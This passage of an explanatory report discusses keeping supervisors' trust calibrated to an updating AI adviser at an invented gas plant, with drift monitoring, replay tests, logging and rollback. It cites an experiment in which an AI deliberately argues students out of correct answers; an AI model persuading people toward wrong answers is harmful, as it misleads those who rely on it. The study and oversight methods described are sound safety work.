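### Keeping a fallback that people can use

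Overriding the adviser requires someone who can manage without it, but people may gradually lose that ability as they use it. Gaube and colleagues list causes including less practice, a tendency to leave thinking to the machine and a lack of feedback on one's own judgement. They cite research on endoscopists who may have lost skill after working with AI. The people who oversee the adviser still need this expertise, even though the adviser makes it less necessary.

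Real outages are too rare to keep supervisors' skills fresh. If the gas plant's adviser fails once a year and six supervisors share the shifts equally, each will face an outage about once every six years. The plant therefore has to schedule practice. Each supervisor could work one shift a quarter with the adviser's advice hidden, using the fixed alarms, raw readings and crews' inspection reports. The adviser can keep running while a second person watches its output, so that a serious alert still reaches the control room.

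These shifts test the fallback as well as the supervisor. Fixed alarm limits may be years out of date, and the person who could judge a bearing by its sound may have retired. If supervisors repeatedly miss faults that the adviser detects, switching the adviser off is no longer safe, and the plant has to improve the fallback before it can count the power to switch it off as a safeguard.

The plant should also limit how long it will run on the fallback. If a compressor has a 0.03 chance of failing unnoticed each day while the adviser is off, the chance of such a failure over three days is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9 per cent. A sensible rule might allow one shift without the adviser, then require an inspection, and then a shutdown if neither the adviser nor the reference version is available. Someone should approve that rule in advance, because a supervisor who has just switched the adviser off will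 be under pressure to keep the compressor running.

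## Keeping operators' trust in line with a changing adviser

A supervisor with the authority to reject advice also has to judge when to do so. Trust calibration is how closely operators' reliance on the adviser matches its accuracy in each kind of case. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. An update can cause both at once by making the adviser less accurate in some kinds of case and more accurate in others.

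The examples below, like the gas plant, are invented. In them, advice is right if it matches the action that engineers later judged to be better, based on the readings, the inspection results and the plant's costs. Supervisors cannot judge the advice by whether a failure followed, because an alert can be right even if the compressor would have kept running.

### Why average trust is the wrong target

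Suppose the adviser recommends either stopping or running a compressor in 100 cases and is right in 80. Two supervisors each follow it 80 times. One rejects the 20 wrong recommendations and so decides all 100 cases correctly. The other rejects 20 at random. On average, this supervisor rejects 16 right recommendations and follows 16 wrong ones, and so decides 68 cases correctly, fewer than the 80 the adviser would have got right alone.

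Two supervisors can each rely on the adviser exactly as often as it is right, and might score the same on a trust questionnaire, even if only one of them knows where it fails. That supervisor may have noticed, for example, that the adviser overestimates the risk when a compressor runs at low load. Researchers call this knowledge a mental model. Operators build it by working with one version of the adviser, so an update can make it false.

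### When a more accurate adviser makes the team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of how well an update fits users' experience of the old version. The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

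Suppose the gas plant's provider releases an update and runs both versions on the same 100 cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. With the old version, experienced supervisors followed its 80 correct recommendations and corrected the other 20, so the team got all 100 cases right. If their habits don't change, they will still follow the adviser in the first 80 cases, where it now makes 10 mistakes. They will also keep using their own judgment in the other 20, so the adviser's 18 improvements there make no difference. The team will get 90 cases right instead of 100, even though the adviser has improved from 80 to 88.

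If the old version was right in a share *a* of cases and operators corrected all its errors, the team's accuracy just after the update is

1 − *a* × (1 − compatibility)

which is 1 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.9 here. The new version's overall accuracy does not appear in this formula. Even if the update had fixed all 20 of the old errors, the team would still have dropped to 90.

Real operators miss some errors, so suppose they caught only a share *k* of the old version's 20. The team then got 80 + 20*k* cases right before the update. Afterwards it gets 88 + 2*k* right on average, because operators now benefit from some of the improvements. The update therefore changes the team's score by 8 − 18*k*. If operators caught more than four ninths (about 44 per cent) of the old errors, the update makes the team worse until they relearn, so incompatible updates do the most harm at sites whose operators know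 the adviser well.

Bansal and colleagues also found this effect in experiments with people on a platform called CAJA, where participants make repeated decisions with an AI's help and learn when it fails. According to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, an update at cycle 75 that contradicted what users had learned lowered the team's performance. The researchers then found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks.

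Their remedy is to change what the training process minimises. In simplified form, it becomes

ordinary error + *λ* × new error

where new error counts only mistakes on cases the old version got right. A larger *λ* makes the update more compatible but usually costs some accuracy. Microsoft notes that when this sacrifice is too great, users will need an explanation of how the model has changed.

The compatibility score counts all new errors equally, but 10 needless shutdowns cost the gas plant 10 units and 10 missed failures cost it 490. The plant should therefore calculate the score separately for compressors with dangerous defects. The replay test on stored defects, proposed earlier, in effect requires a score of 1 for those cases.

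The score also depends on which old version the provider compares the new one with. If each of ten small updates has a compatibility of 0.98 with the version before it, compatibility with the original could fall to about 0.98^10, or 0.82. To check whether supervisors' knowledge is still valid, the plant has to compare the current version with the one on which they last trained.

### Showing people what an update changed

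A provider might just announce each update, or it might demonstrate what changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) compared four ways of doing this in *Assessing Policy Updates*. They recruited 308 people online and analysed results from 280. Each participant watched a software agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected the moves they disagreed with. Five times, the system replaced the agent with whichever of several pre-trained versions best matched the participant's corrections.

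The researchers told participants in advance that an update could make the agent better or worse. What participants saw next depended on their group:

- The control group (69 people) read a notice of the update, which took effect automatically.
- The same-context group (62 people) watched the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- The random-context group (76 people) watched both versions on a randomly chosen board.
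- The salient-contrast group (73 people) watched both versions on the board where their scores differed most.

Every group except the control group then chose whether to adopt the update. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it picked the version with the higher average score on 18 boards. When the new version was worse, 72.7 per cent of choices in the salient-contrast group were correct. In the same-context group, whose members had watched the effect of their own corrections, the figure was 42.0 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

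The same-context group did better at judging whether the agent had improved on the board they had corrected. When an update helped on that board, 89.8 per cent of their choices were correct, against 77.7 per cent in the salient-contrast group. But the same-context group apparently assumed that the improvement they had seen applied everywhere. A gas plant could lead its supervisors to make the same mistake by replaying only last week's needless alert to show that the adviser no longer raises it.

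The salient-contrast group also ended up with better agents, which averaged a score of 9.77, compared with 9.02 in the random group and 8.11 in the control group. Participants could choose whether they or their agent would play the next round for a chance to earn a bonus. In the salient-contrast group, those who chose the agent tended to have better agents than those who chose to play themselves. The other groups showed no such difference.

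Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to how much the demonstrations had helped. The three groups that saw demonstrations rated them about equally, and the same-context group rated its demonstrations higher for showing how participants' feedback had changed the agent. A plant that judges briefings by whether supervisors say they are useful could therefore choose the wrong kind.

Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that the task was a simple game and the participants were not experts. The researchers also knew the correct score for every board, so they could find the most informative contrast exactly. A plant can do this only for stored cases with known outcomes, and the most dramatic contrast it finds may not be typical. Still, the difference for harmful updates is large, and the method needs little more than the ability to replay old cases.

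Earlier studies of updates mostly examined what people thought of the system. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and Yin, in which changes to a model's explanations affected how accurate and consistent the model seemed. They also cite a 2024 study by Pareek and colleagues, in which just telling people about an update helped restore their trust after a failure, though this is an advantage only if the update fixed the fault.

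### How quickly people learn a new version

Operators will eventually notice that an adviser has changed, but they may take a long time. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between tasks. Participants carried part of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next, so a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task meant a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they changed their beliefs at about half the rate the evidence justified.

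The benchmark was Bayes' rule, which in this setting has a simple form. Suppose someone believes that the AI is right with probability *p*₀, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from *S* earlier cases. After *c* correct and *f* wrong answers, the belief should be

(*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Hiding an update makes even a perfectly rational supervisor slow to notice that the adviser has got worse. Suppose a supervisor at the gas plant has seen the old version be right in 80 of 100 cases, and the new version is then right in only 5 of the next 10. A supervisor who does not know about the update will treat all 110 cases as one record, and their estimate of the adviser's accuracy should fall only from 0.80 to 0.77. A supervisor who knows might give the old record the weight of just 10 cases, and their estimate should fall to 0.65. If people adjust their estimates only half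 as much as they should, the two figures become about 0.79 and 0.73.

People can learn faster when they get immediate feedback on every case. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the only useful clue was the AI's reported confidence. The AI was right half the time. Its confidence matched its accuracy for some participants, but for others it was too high, too low or reversed. In the reversed condition, high confidence meant a likely error.

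Participants with an overconfident AI got 55 per cent of their judgements right in the first 10 of 50 trials and 87 per cent in the last 10. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62 to 19 per cent. Participants with an underconfident AI improved about as much. The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent, and 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the signal, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups.

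So supervisors can probably get used to an update that makes all the adviser's estimates run somewhat high. They will have more trouble if readings that used to mean safety now mean danger, as might happen after a change to a sensor filter. At one alert a night, a gas plant would need 50 nights to give supervisors 50 cases with immediate feedback, even if a crew opened every machine, whereas the 5 per cent rule can reach its cap in four nights.

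### When beliefs and reliance come apart

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) later reanalysed the same experiment in *The Belief Update Gate*, looking at individual answers instead of averages. After feedback, 67.3 per cent of participants' stated beliefs did not change. Those that did change moved almost as far as Bayes' rule required. The slow average change was therefore largely a mixture of unchanged beliefs and nearly full updates.

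People may learn something and still give the same answer, because they round their answers or grow tired of the question. But those who never changed their answers ended up 29.5 points from the truth, compared with 21.1 points for the rest. Biswas and colleagues distinguish three problems: feedback may fail to change a belief, change it too little, or change it while the person goes on relying on the AI as before.

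*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) gives an example of the third problem. In the experiment, 377 people estimated from photographs of faces the probability that each person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. The researchers told about half of the participants how the AI worked, that it was right about 76 per cent of the time, and how its accuracy differed between people over and under 21. This information made some of that group's beliefs about the AI more accurate, but they used its advice in much the same way as the participants who did not receive it.

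Both groups also relied too little on the AI. They judged 61.8 per cent of faces correctly before seeing its advice and 66.2 per cent afterwards, while the AI alone was right about 76.3 per cent. Telling supervisors in a release note that the gas plant's adviser is now right in 88 cases out of 100 would probably do little to change how they use it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied reliance on very bad advice. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI always argued for the correct answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth discussion of the third experiment (420 participants), the AI tried to talk each student out of a correct answer they had been very confident about.

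| Form of advice | Feedback after each question | Persuaded by an AI that had been right | Persuaded by an AI that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Feedback made students more responsive to the AI's record. Without it, they were about as likely to follow an AI that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times, and the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong AI as less accurate than the helpful one, but they were just as often persuaded by it.

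The one-line hints resemble a compressor alert more than the conversations do, and they persuaded fewer people. But the lesson about feedback still applies strongly to the gas plant, where missed defects often leave no record. Supervisors will not learn from experience alone when to distrust the absence of an alert, so the plant has to give them feedback in another way.

### Automation bias and evidence from professionals

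Automation bias is the tendency to use a system's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy compressor because of a wrong alert, and errors of omission, such as ignoring a strange noise because there is no alert. Errors of omission are the greater danger at the gas plant. A rising threshold makes them more likely, because supervisors get fewer alerts and may take this as a sign that the machines are healthy.

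Professionals can also trust AI too little. Kovach and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues of how radiologists used AI predictions when assessing X-rays. The results suggested that the radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the researchers called automation neglect. By contrast, many of the doctors who used Watson for Oncology were unable to challenge its advice. A plant therefore cannot assume that its experienced supervisors will all trust the AI too much, or all trust it too little.

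Expert knowledge may protect people from some bad advice. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students began with questions on which they were confident. Before the AI had any track record, it persuaded those who disagreed with it 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. On questions where students were unsure, being right gave the AI no such advantage. By analogy, a supervisor with twenty years' experience of bearings may well catch a wrong estimate for a worn bearing, but could be no better than anyone else at spotting an error when a new feed gas produces unfamiliar readings.

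None of these experiments involved control-room staff whose adviser changed during their work. They show what can go wrong and which remedies are promising, but the plant will have to measure its own supervisors' reliance on the adviser.

### Where explanations fail to help

Explaining each recommendation is a partial remedy because the explanations cover only the current version of the system. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls what they leave out "update opacity", meaning that even experts cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

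One could object that human experts change their minds too, often without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about why their advice has changed, and that unexplained changes in human advice also cause trouble. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent changes to the rules on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful.

Hatherley considers two ways of explaining the change itself. A bi-factual explanation accounts for the difference between two actual cases, such as the old version rating last month's compressor at 0.015 and the new version rating a similar one at 0.03. Like other explanations generated after the fact, it only approximates the real reason and may be falsely reassuring. An update card lists what has changed, including accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. It is simpler to produce, but becomes impractical if the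 model changes every other day, and its general figures may not help a supervisor with a particular alert. Both methods give operators more to read.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that ordinary explanations rarely allow a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone. At the gas plant, an explanation is most likely to help if it gives the supervisor something to check. A supervisor who reads "Vibration at the drive-end bearing has doubled since Monday" can send a crew to test the bearing with a handheld sensor, but a list of the model's most important variables wouldn't tell the crew what to test.

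### Briefing supervisors before a change

The gas plant can turn these findings into a procedure that begins with a briefing before each significant update. Engineers replay stored cases through the old and new versions and select those where the advice differs. In the 100-case example, they would select 28 cases, made up of the 10 new errors and the 18 corrected ones. Both versions give the same advice in the other 72, so supervisors would learn nothing about the change from them.

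If the engineers can describe the 10 new errors, they should first ask whether to release the update. They might retrain the model with a penalty for new errors, or keep the old version for the affected kind of case. If they still think the update is worthwhile, they should show supervisors all 10 new errors, grouped by type, with the most serious first. They should also show several of the 18 improvements, since a briefing that shows only mistakes would encourage supervisors to reject good advice. Solomon and colleagues recommend combining striking contrasts with familiar cases.

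The briefing should state how common each type of failure is, because supervisors who remember one dramatic example could otherwise conclude that the adviser now fails all the time. The briefing should end with a specific instruction, such as "Check the oil temperature yourself before accepting a low estimate at high load", because people can believe that an adviser has changed and still act as before.

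### Test cases and the supervisor's own view

After the briefing, each supervisor works through test cases from the plant's records with known answers, including some in which the adviser is wrong. Some cases should show a defective machine with no alert, because supervisors get the least feedback on these in normal work. Supervisors learn the correct answer straight after each case, as participants did in the experiments where reliance improved.

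In each test case, the supervisor first sees only the readings and records a decision to stop or run, then sees the advice and makes a final decision. This order, which Kovach and colleagues also used, lets an observer see what the advice changed. Suppose supervisors followed wrong advice 18 times. If their first answer was right in 11 of those cases, they abandoned it after seeing the advice, and they need practice in recognising when the adviser is wrong. In the other 7, their first answer was already wrong, so they may need to learn more about compressors.

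The plant should not delay a live alert to ask for the supervisor's opinion. It can ask during test cases and the quarterly shifts when advice is hidden. It also has to exclude the answers from the data the adviser learns from, so that a practice session does not move the alert threshold as a real rejection would.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance separately

Two simple rates describe the results:

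over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

The plant should calculate both for each kind of case. Suppose six supervisors each complete 20 test cases after the update. Ten cover high-load running, where the old version was reliable and the new one makes more mistakes. The other ten cover low-load running, where the old version was often wrong and the new one is much better.

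| Kind of case | Wrong advice followed | Over-reliance | Right advice rejected | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High load | 16 of 18 | 89% | 1 of 42 | 2% |
| Low load | 2 of 6 | 33% | 17 of 54 | 31% |
| All cases | 18 of 24 | 75% | 18 of 96 | 19% |

The supervisors are still working with the old version of the adviser in mind, trusting it too much at high load and too little at low load. Their trust looks perfect on average because they followed 96 of the 120 recommendations and the adviser was also right in 96, or 80 per cent in each case.

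Li and Steyvers use a calibration error that does not let such mistakes cancel out. Adapted to the plant, it is

calibration error = sum over kinds of case of (share of cases × |share followed − share right|)

At high load, supervisors followed 95 per cent of the advice, and 70 per cent was right. At low load, they followed 65 per cent, and 90 per cent was right. Both gaps are 25 points, so the calibration error is 0.25, although the gaps run in opposite directions and average to zero. The calibration error helps track progress, but it cannot replace the two rates. A supervisor who followed 70 per cent of high-load advice at random would have no calibration error at high load but would still make many mistakes.

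The plant should also separately count the cases in which a defective machine stays running. If 2 of the 18 wrong recommendations that supervisors followed were missing alerts on machines about to fail, and the other 16 were needless shutdowns, the total cost would be 2 × 49 + 16 = 114, with the two missing alerts accounting for 98.

### Levels that trigger retraining or a pause

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a prototype that monitors people's trust in a chatbot while they use it for hiring, financial and legal tasks. The prototype estimates a person's trust, *H*, from how often they accept the chatbot's output and how they rate it, and the chatbot's trustworthiness, *M*, from evidence about its performance. It reports over-trust if the trust gap, *H* − *M*, is above a threshold *τ*, and under-trust if the gap is below −*τ*. In either case, it displays a warning and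 prompts the chatbot to respond.

The gas plant could copy the fixed trigger levels but not the use of a single gap, because the supervisors in the table would have a gap of zero and trigger no warning. After recording 144 steps in 15 sessions, Ding and colleagues similarly recommend basing the decision on the underlying evidence instead of the difference between two summary scores. They also found that their prototype responded to over-trust with explanations, whereas corrections had narrowed the gap in all six cases they observed. Six cases are very few, but the result is another reason to show supervisors the adviser's actual mistakes.

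The plant might set these levels:

| Test result | Response |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance above 20% in any kind of case | Brief supervisors again on that kind and retest them within a week |
| Over-reliance above 50%, or still above 20% after a second briefing | The process safety manager pauses adaptation |
| A supervisor leaves a machine with a known dangerous defect running because there is no alert | Review the case with that supervisor before their next night shift |
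| Under-reliance above 20% in any kind of case | Find out why supervisors reject the advice, then brief them on the improvements |

In the example, the high-load result would lead to a pause. A pause prevents further changes but does not teach supervisors how the current version behaves, so the manager also has to retrain them or return to the version they know, if it still gives safe advice.

The right kind of retraining depends on what has gone wrong. After the test, the plant can ask supervisors how often they think the adviser is right at high load. If they still say "nearly always", the briefing has not changed their beliefs, and a running total of the adviser's mistakes might work better. If they know it is often wrong but follow it anyway, more information probably won't help. They may need practice checking the readings themselves, or relief from production pressure.

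Supervisors followed wrong advice in 2 of 6 cases at low load and 16 of 18 at high load. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent at low load and from about 65 to 99 per cent at high load. Even these ranges are too narrow, because all six supervisors answered the same few questions. The plant can act on the high-load result immediately but should collect more low-load cases before drawing conclusions about over-reliance at low load.

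### What the procedure costs

If each test case takes three minutes, 20 cases take an hour per supervisor, or six hours for all six. That comes to 72 hours a year with monthly updates and 312 with weekly ones, not counting the time engineers spend preparing the cases. A plant that cannot spare this time cannot keep its supervisors familiar with an adviser that changes so often. It can instead collect small changes and release them together a few times a year, with one briefing per release.

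Alert fatigue is a more serious problem. Most of the plant's alerts are already needless, and adding one test alert for every real one in the live control room would double the total. Supervisors might also dismiss a real alert as a test, or shut down a healthy compressor after mistaking a test for a real alert. The tests therefore belong in a simulator or a scheduled session away from the live controls. Supervisors may be more careful there than during a night shift, so the plant should treat the results as optimistic.

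The test can leave supervisors with too little trust in the adviser, because measuring over-reliance requires more wrong advice than they meet in normal work. Telling them the real error rates afterwards will help a little, though the experiment with faces suggests that figures alone rarely change how people act. It is better to end the session with a run of cases in which the adviser is wrong about as often as it is in normal work.

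Asking supervisors to give their own answer first may also make them stick to it, which would increase under-reliance. Frequent questions about trust can produce careless answers, and Biswas and colleagues list fatigue as one possible reason so many stated beliefs never changed. Asking once after each briefing is enough. Between updates, the plant can learn more from what supervisors do when the adviser is wrong than from another questionnaire.

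## Checking and recording the system's changes in service

Tests of supervisors show how well they use the adviser, but not whether its changes have made the advice better or worse. The most direct way to find out is to count the dangerous faults the adviser catches, but this takes years at a single plant.

### Why outcomes arrive too slowly

Suppose the invented gas plant has six real precursors a year, meaning defects that would lead to a dangerous compressor failure if nobody acted. The process safety manager wants to be 95 per cent confident that the adviser misses fewer than 10 per cent of them. By the same calculation that required 59 stored defects for a replay test, the adviser has to catch 29 precursors in a row, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047. At six a year, that takes almost five years.

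If the adviser misses one precursor, it has to catch 45 out of 46, which takes nearly eight years. Even a good adviser can easily fail the test, since one that misses only 5 per cent of precursors has a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. The plant also has to learn about every precursor without relying on alerts, or the missed ones will not be counted.

Parameters can change much faster than this. Under the 5 per cent rule, the threshold can rise from 0.02 to 0.0243 in four nights. The chance of at least one precursor appearing in those four nights is about 6 per cent. After five years of such changes, the 29 cases would be spread over many versions and would provide little evidence about the current one.

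Ten similar plants running the same version could collect 29 cases in about six months. But once each adviser has learned from its own plant's supervisors, the versions differ, so evidence from other plants becomes less useful.

The manager needs checks that detect the rise sooner. Suppose the adviser normally issues four alerts a week, and the rise to 0.0243 removes 18 per cent of them. The table shows roughly how long each check would take to reveal the rise.

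| Check | Time until it reveals the rise |
|---|---|
| Watching the parameters | The same night |
| Replaying dangerous cases | The same night, if a stored case has a rating between 0.02 and 0.0243 |
| Running the reference version in parallel | About 10 days |
| Testing for a change in the alert rate | About 22 weeks |
| Counting caught precursors | Years |

The faster checks mostly show that the advice has changed. Engineers still have to judge whether it has changed for the worse.

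### Watching the parameters

The adviser can notify the manager whenever it changes a parameter. The message should include the old and new values, the distance from the reference version and the feedback that triggered the change.

For parameters that can move both ways, such as bearing failure rates, the direction of the steps is also informative. If upward and downward steps were equally likely, six in a row in the same direction would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Steady wear can produce the same pattern, so the manager should compare any such run with the crews' inspection reports.

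A manager who receives messages about every small change may stop reading them. The plant could instead send a message only when a parameter has used half its permitted range. For the threshold, this would delay the first message from the first night to the third, which is probably acceptable for a parameter with a firm cap.

Watching individual parameters works poorly for a learned model with thousands of coefficients, because few of them mean anything by themselves. It also misses small changes that add up and changes outside the adviser, such as a new noise filter in a vibration sensor. Engineers have to look at the advice to detect those.

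### Replaying dangerous cases

After every change, engineers can replay the stored readings from known defects. At six precursors a year, two years of records would contain about 12. Engineers can add simulated cases by altering the readings from a cracked impeller so that the vibration rises faster, more slowly or under a different load. But a hundred variations of one crack provide evidence mostly about that crack, so they cannot replace the 29 separate precursors.

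The test should record whether each alert comes and how early. A version that flags every stored defect, but 12 hours later than before, would pass a test that only counts alerts but would leave supervisors much less time to act.

Engineers should also replay whole sequences of feedback, because the learning rule can be faulty even if the latest version is still acceptable. For example, they could feed 14 rejected alerts to a copy of the adviser and see where the threshold ends up. They could also simulate 100 days of slowly rising vibration to check whether the monitor ever raises an alert. These tests would have exposed the 5 per cent rule and the shifting baseline before either affected a real compressor. The copy must be separate from the live system, or the live adviser will learn from the test.

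How strict the pass mark should be depends on how much harm a delay would do. Suppose the plant has 40 test cases, and a harmless change has a 1 per cent chance of turning any one of them into a miss. If the plant allows no new misses, it will stop about 33 per cent of harmless changes (1 − 0.99^40). Allowing one new miss reduces this to about 6 per cent, but that miss might be a serious fault. A sensible compromise is to hold back any change that causes a new miss until an engineer has examined the case.

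Replay cannot test for faults that nobody has recorded or imagined. If a new feed gas damages seals in an unfamiliar way, the adviser could pass all 40 cases and still miss the damage.

### Running the reference version in parallel

The plant can run the reference version alongside the current one on the same live readings, without showing the reference version's advice to the supervisor. Engineers then review the cases where only one version raises an alert. At the gas plant, the rise to 0.0243 would remove 0.72 alerts a week, so the two versions would differ about once every 10 days.

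Engineers can detect a changed threshold quickly from disagreements, but they need much longer to learn from them whether the change was harmful. If the estimates are accurate, only about one in 45 of the suppressed alerts would have been followed by a failure within 24 hours, and the plant would wait more than a year, on average, for one such failure. Engineers should therefore check whether inspections supported the change or only rejected alerts did.

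Sending a crew to each compressor that only the reference version flags also provides inspection results for machines for which the current version raised no alert. The plant could ignore disagreements in which the reference version's estimate is barely above 0.02. If that excluded half of them, crews would make half as many visits, but the average wait for the first useful disagreement would double to about 20 days. When the reference version gives a high estimate and the current version raises no alert, the control room should be told immediately.

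The main weakness of parallel running is that both versions can be wrong at the same time. They share the same sensors, and both may fail to detect a new kind of fault. The reference version has to keep its original baseline for normal vibration, or both versions will miss the same slow deterioration.

### Testing for a change in the alert rate

The number of alerts varies from week to week even when nothing has changed. With an average of four a week, a week with no more than one alert occurs about 9 per cent of the time, or nearly five times a year, so a warning after every quiet week would soon become a nuisance. A cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small departures from normal and gives a warning when their total is hard to attribute to chance.

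To detect a fall from four alerts a week to two, the plant can use

new total = max(0, old total + 3 − alerts this week)

Three is halfway between the normal rate and the rate the plant wants to detect. In a normal week with four alerts, the total falls by one, but never below zero. In a week with only one alert, it rises by two. The test gives a warning when the total reaches a chosen limit.

| Week | Alerts | Running total |
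|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |

With a limit of 5, the test gives a warning in week 6, although no single week was very unusual. If alerts arrive independently, this limit produces a false warning about once every 80 weeks and takes about 5 weeks to detect a fall to two alerts a week. A limit of 8 produces a false warning about once in ten years but takes about 8 weeks to detect the same fall. Real alerts often come in clusters, because one worn bearing can cause several, so the plant should expect false warnings more often than these estimates.

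A plant that runs ten independent tests of this kind, each with a limit of 5, would get a false warning about every eight weeks. It should therefore use the test only for a few important rates, including one for an excess of alerts.

The test is poor at detecting small changes. After the rise to 0.0243, the plant still gets about 3.3 alerts a week, so the total keeps falling back towards zero and takes about 22 weeks on average to reach 5. The test can also miss two changes that cancel out, because the number of alerts may stay the same if the machines are wearing while the threshold rises. It would also miss an adviser that stopped flagging bearing faults and began flagging healthy machines at the same rate.

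The process safety manager, who reviews the results, should also look for harmless causes, since compressors usually produce fewer alerts after an overhaul. Applying the same test to disagreements between the current and reference versions removes much of this ambiguity, because both monitor the same machines.

### What to record

These checks and any explanation of a particular recommendation depend on records. Suppose the supervisor kept a compressor running on a night when *p* was 0.024 and the threshold had risen to 0.0243. The record should let someone who was not there work out why no alert appeared.

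| What to record | Entry for that night |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Vibration, temperature and pressure readings with their times, sensor filter settings, and hours since the last overhaul |
| Parameter values | Threshold of 0.0243, bearing failure rates, vibration baseline and every other setting that shaped the estimate |
| Version | Software release and an identifier for the complete set of parameters |
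| What the screen showed | Compressor marked as normal, no alert, current threshold displayed |
| Operator's response and reason | Kept the compressor running; no alert to accept or reject |
| Trigger and approval of the last change | Fourth rejected alert; automatic step from 0.0232 to 0.0243; range approved in advance by the process safety manager |

Many systems record only the alerts they raise. Such a log would leave out this night, so the adviser should record every estimate. The full log would need little storage, about one gigabyte a year for each compressor at one estimate a minute and two kilobytes per entry.

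The log needs a separate entry for what the screen showed, because this may differ from what the software calculated. A display that rounds to two decimal places would show both 0.024 and 0.0243 as 0.02. An operator can also misread a correct value when the display does not indicate its mode, as in the X-15 accident.

The supervisor should record the reason for each rejection, so that rejections based on an inspection can be told apart from those due to production pressure. A short list of reasons with space for a comment is enough.

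The control room's clock and the adviser's also have to agree. If they differ by ten minutes, a threshold change may seem to come before the rejection that caused it. The records should be stored where the learning process cannot alter them, since it might otherwise overwrite an old value with the new one.

### Why a version number is not enough

A release number identifies the parameters of a locked system, but not those of a system that learns online. The gas plant's adviser could be version 3.2 all week while its threshold rises from 0.02 on Monday to 0.0243 on Friday. The same compressor at *p* = 0.024 would produce an alert on Monday but not on Friday.

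The provider can keep a record of each version of the system by saving the complete set of parameters after every change. For a large model, it may take less storage to save the reference version and every later change in order. Each recommendation should carry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the parameters, so that an engineer can confirm that the saved set is the one the adviser used.

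The plant should test the record regularly so that it finds any gaps before someone is hurt. Once a week, an engineer could choose a past estimate at random and recreate it from the record. If the calculation does not give the same *p*, something is missing from the record, perhaps a sensor setting or a software library that the provider has updated.

Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes the same gap in business software. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds that shaped the result. The evidence may also be divided between organisations. At the gas plant, the provider may hold the parameters while the deployer holds the sensor data and the supervisor's responses. Their contract should specify who keeps each part, for how long, and how quickly the other side can get it.

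### Going back to the reference version

When a check finds a harmful change, the manager can roll the adviser back to the reference version. If there is time, the plant should work in this order:

1. Pause learning and save the current version with its records.
2. Replay recent readings through the reference version to see whether its advice is still safe.
3. Tell the supervisors and the people responsible for connected systems what will change.
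4. Switch versions, and keep the withdrawn one running in parallel for a while.

If the current version is clearly dangerous, the plant should switch first and complete the remaining steps afterwards. Ghanem includes a similar precaution for cyber defences. When the system detects a possible destructive attack, it checks that backups are ready, recovery paths work and security logs are intact before it imposes strong containment.

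A rollback can be dangerous if the reference version is out of date. In the earlier feed gas example, the reference version rates a compressor's risk at 0.015 when the true risk has risen to 0.03. Suppose the adviser has correctly learned the higher figure but has also raised its alert threshold for bad reasons. A full rollback restores the correct threshold of 0.02, but it also returns the compressor's estimate to 0.015, so the alert disappears. If the reference version fails the replay in step 2, the plant should use its fixed alarms and extra inspections until engineers have tested a corrected version.

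Engineers may have adjusted other software to suit the newer version. Suppose a maintenance-planning program ranks compressors by *p* and sends crews to those above a certain value. Its engineers raised that value after the adviser began giving worn bearings higher estimates. A rollback lowers the estimates again, and some worn bearings may drop off the inspection list. The plant needs a list of every system that uses the adviser's output, and should test those systems with both versions.

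Supervisors also adapt to the new version. In the invented 100-case example from the previous section, the old version was wrong in 18 cases that the new version got right. Supervisors who had learned to correct all the new version's mistakes would get those 18 cases wrong just after a rollback, compared with 10 after the original update. They therefore need a briefing for a rollback, as for any other significant change.

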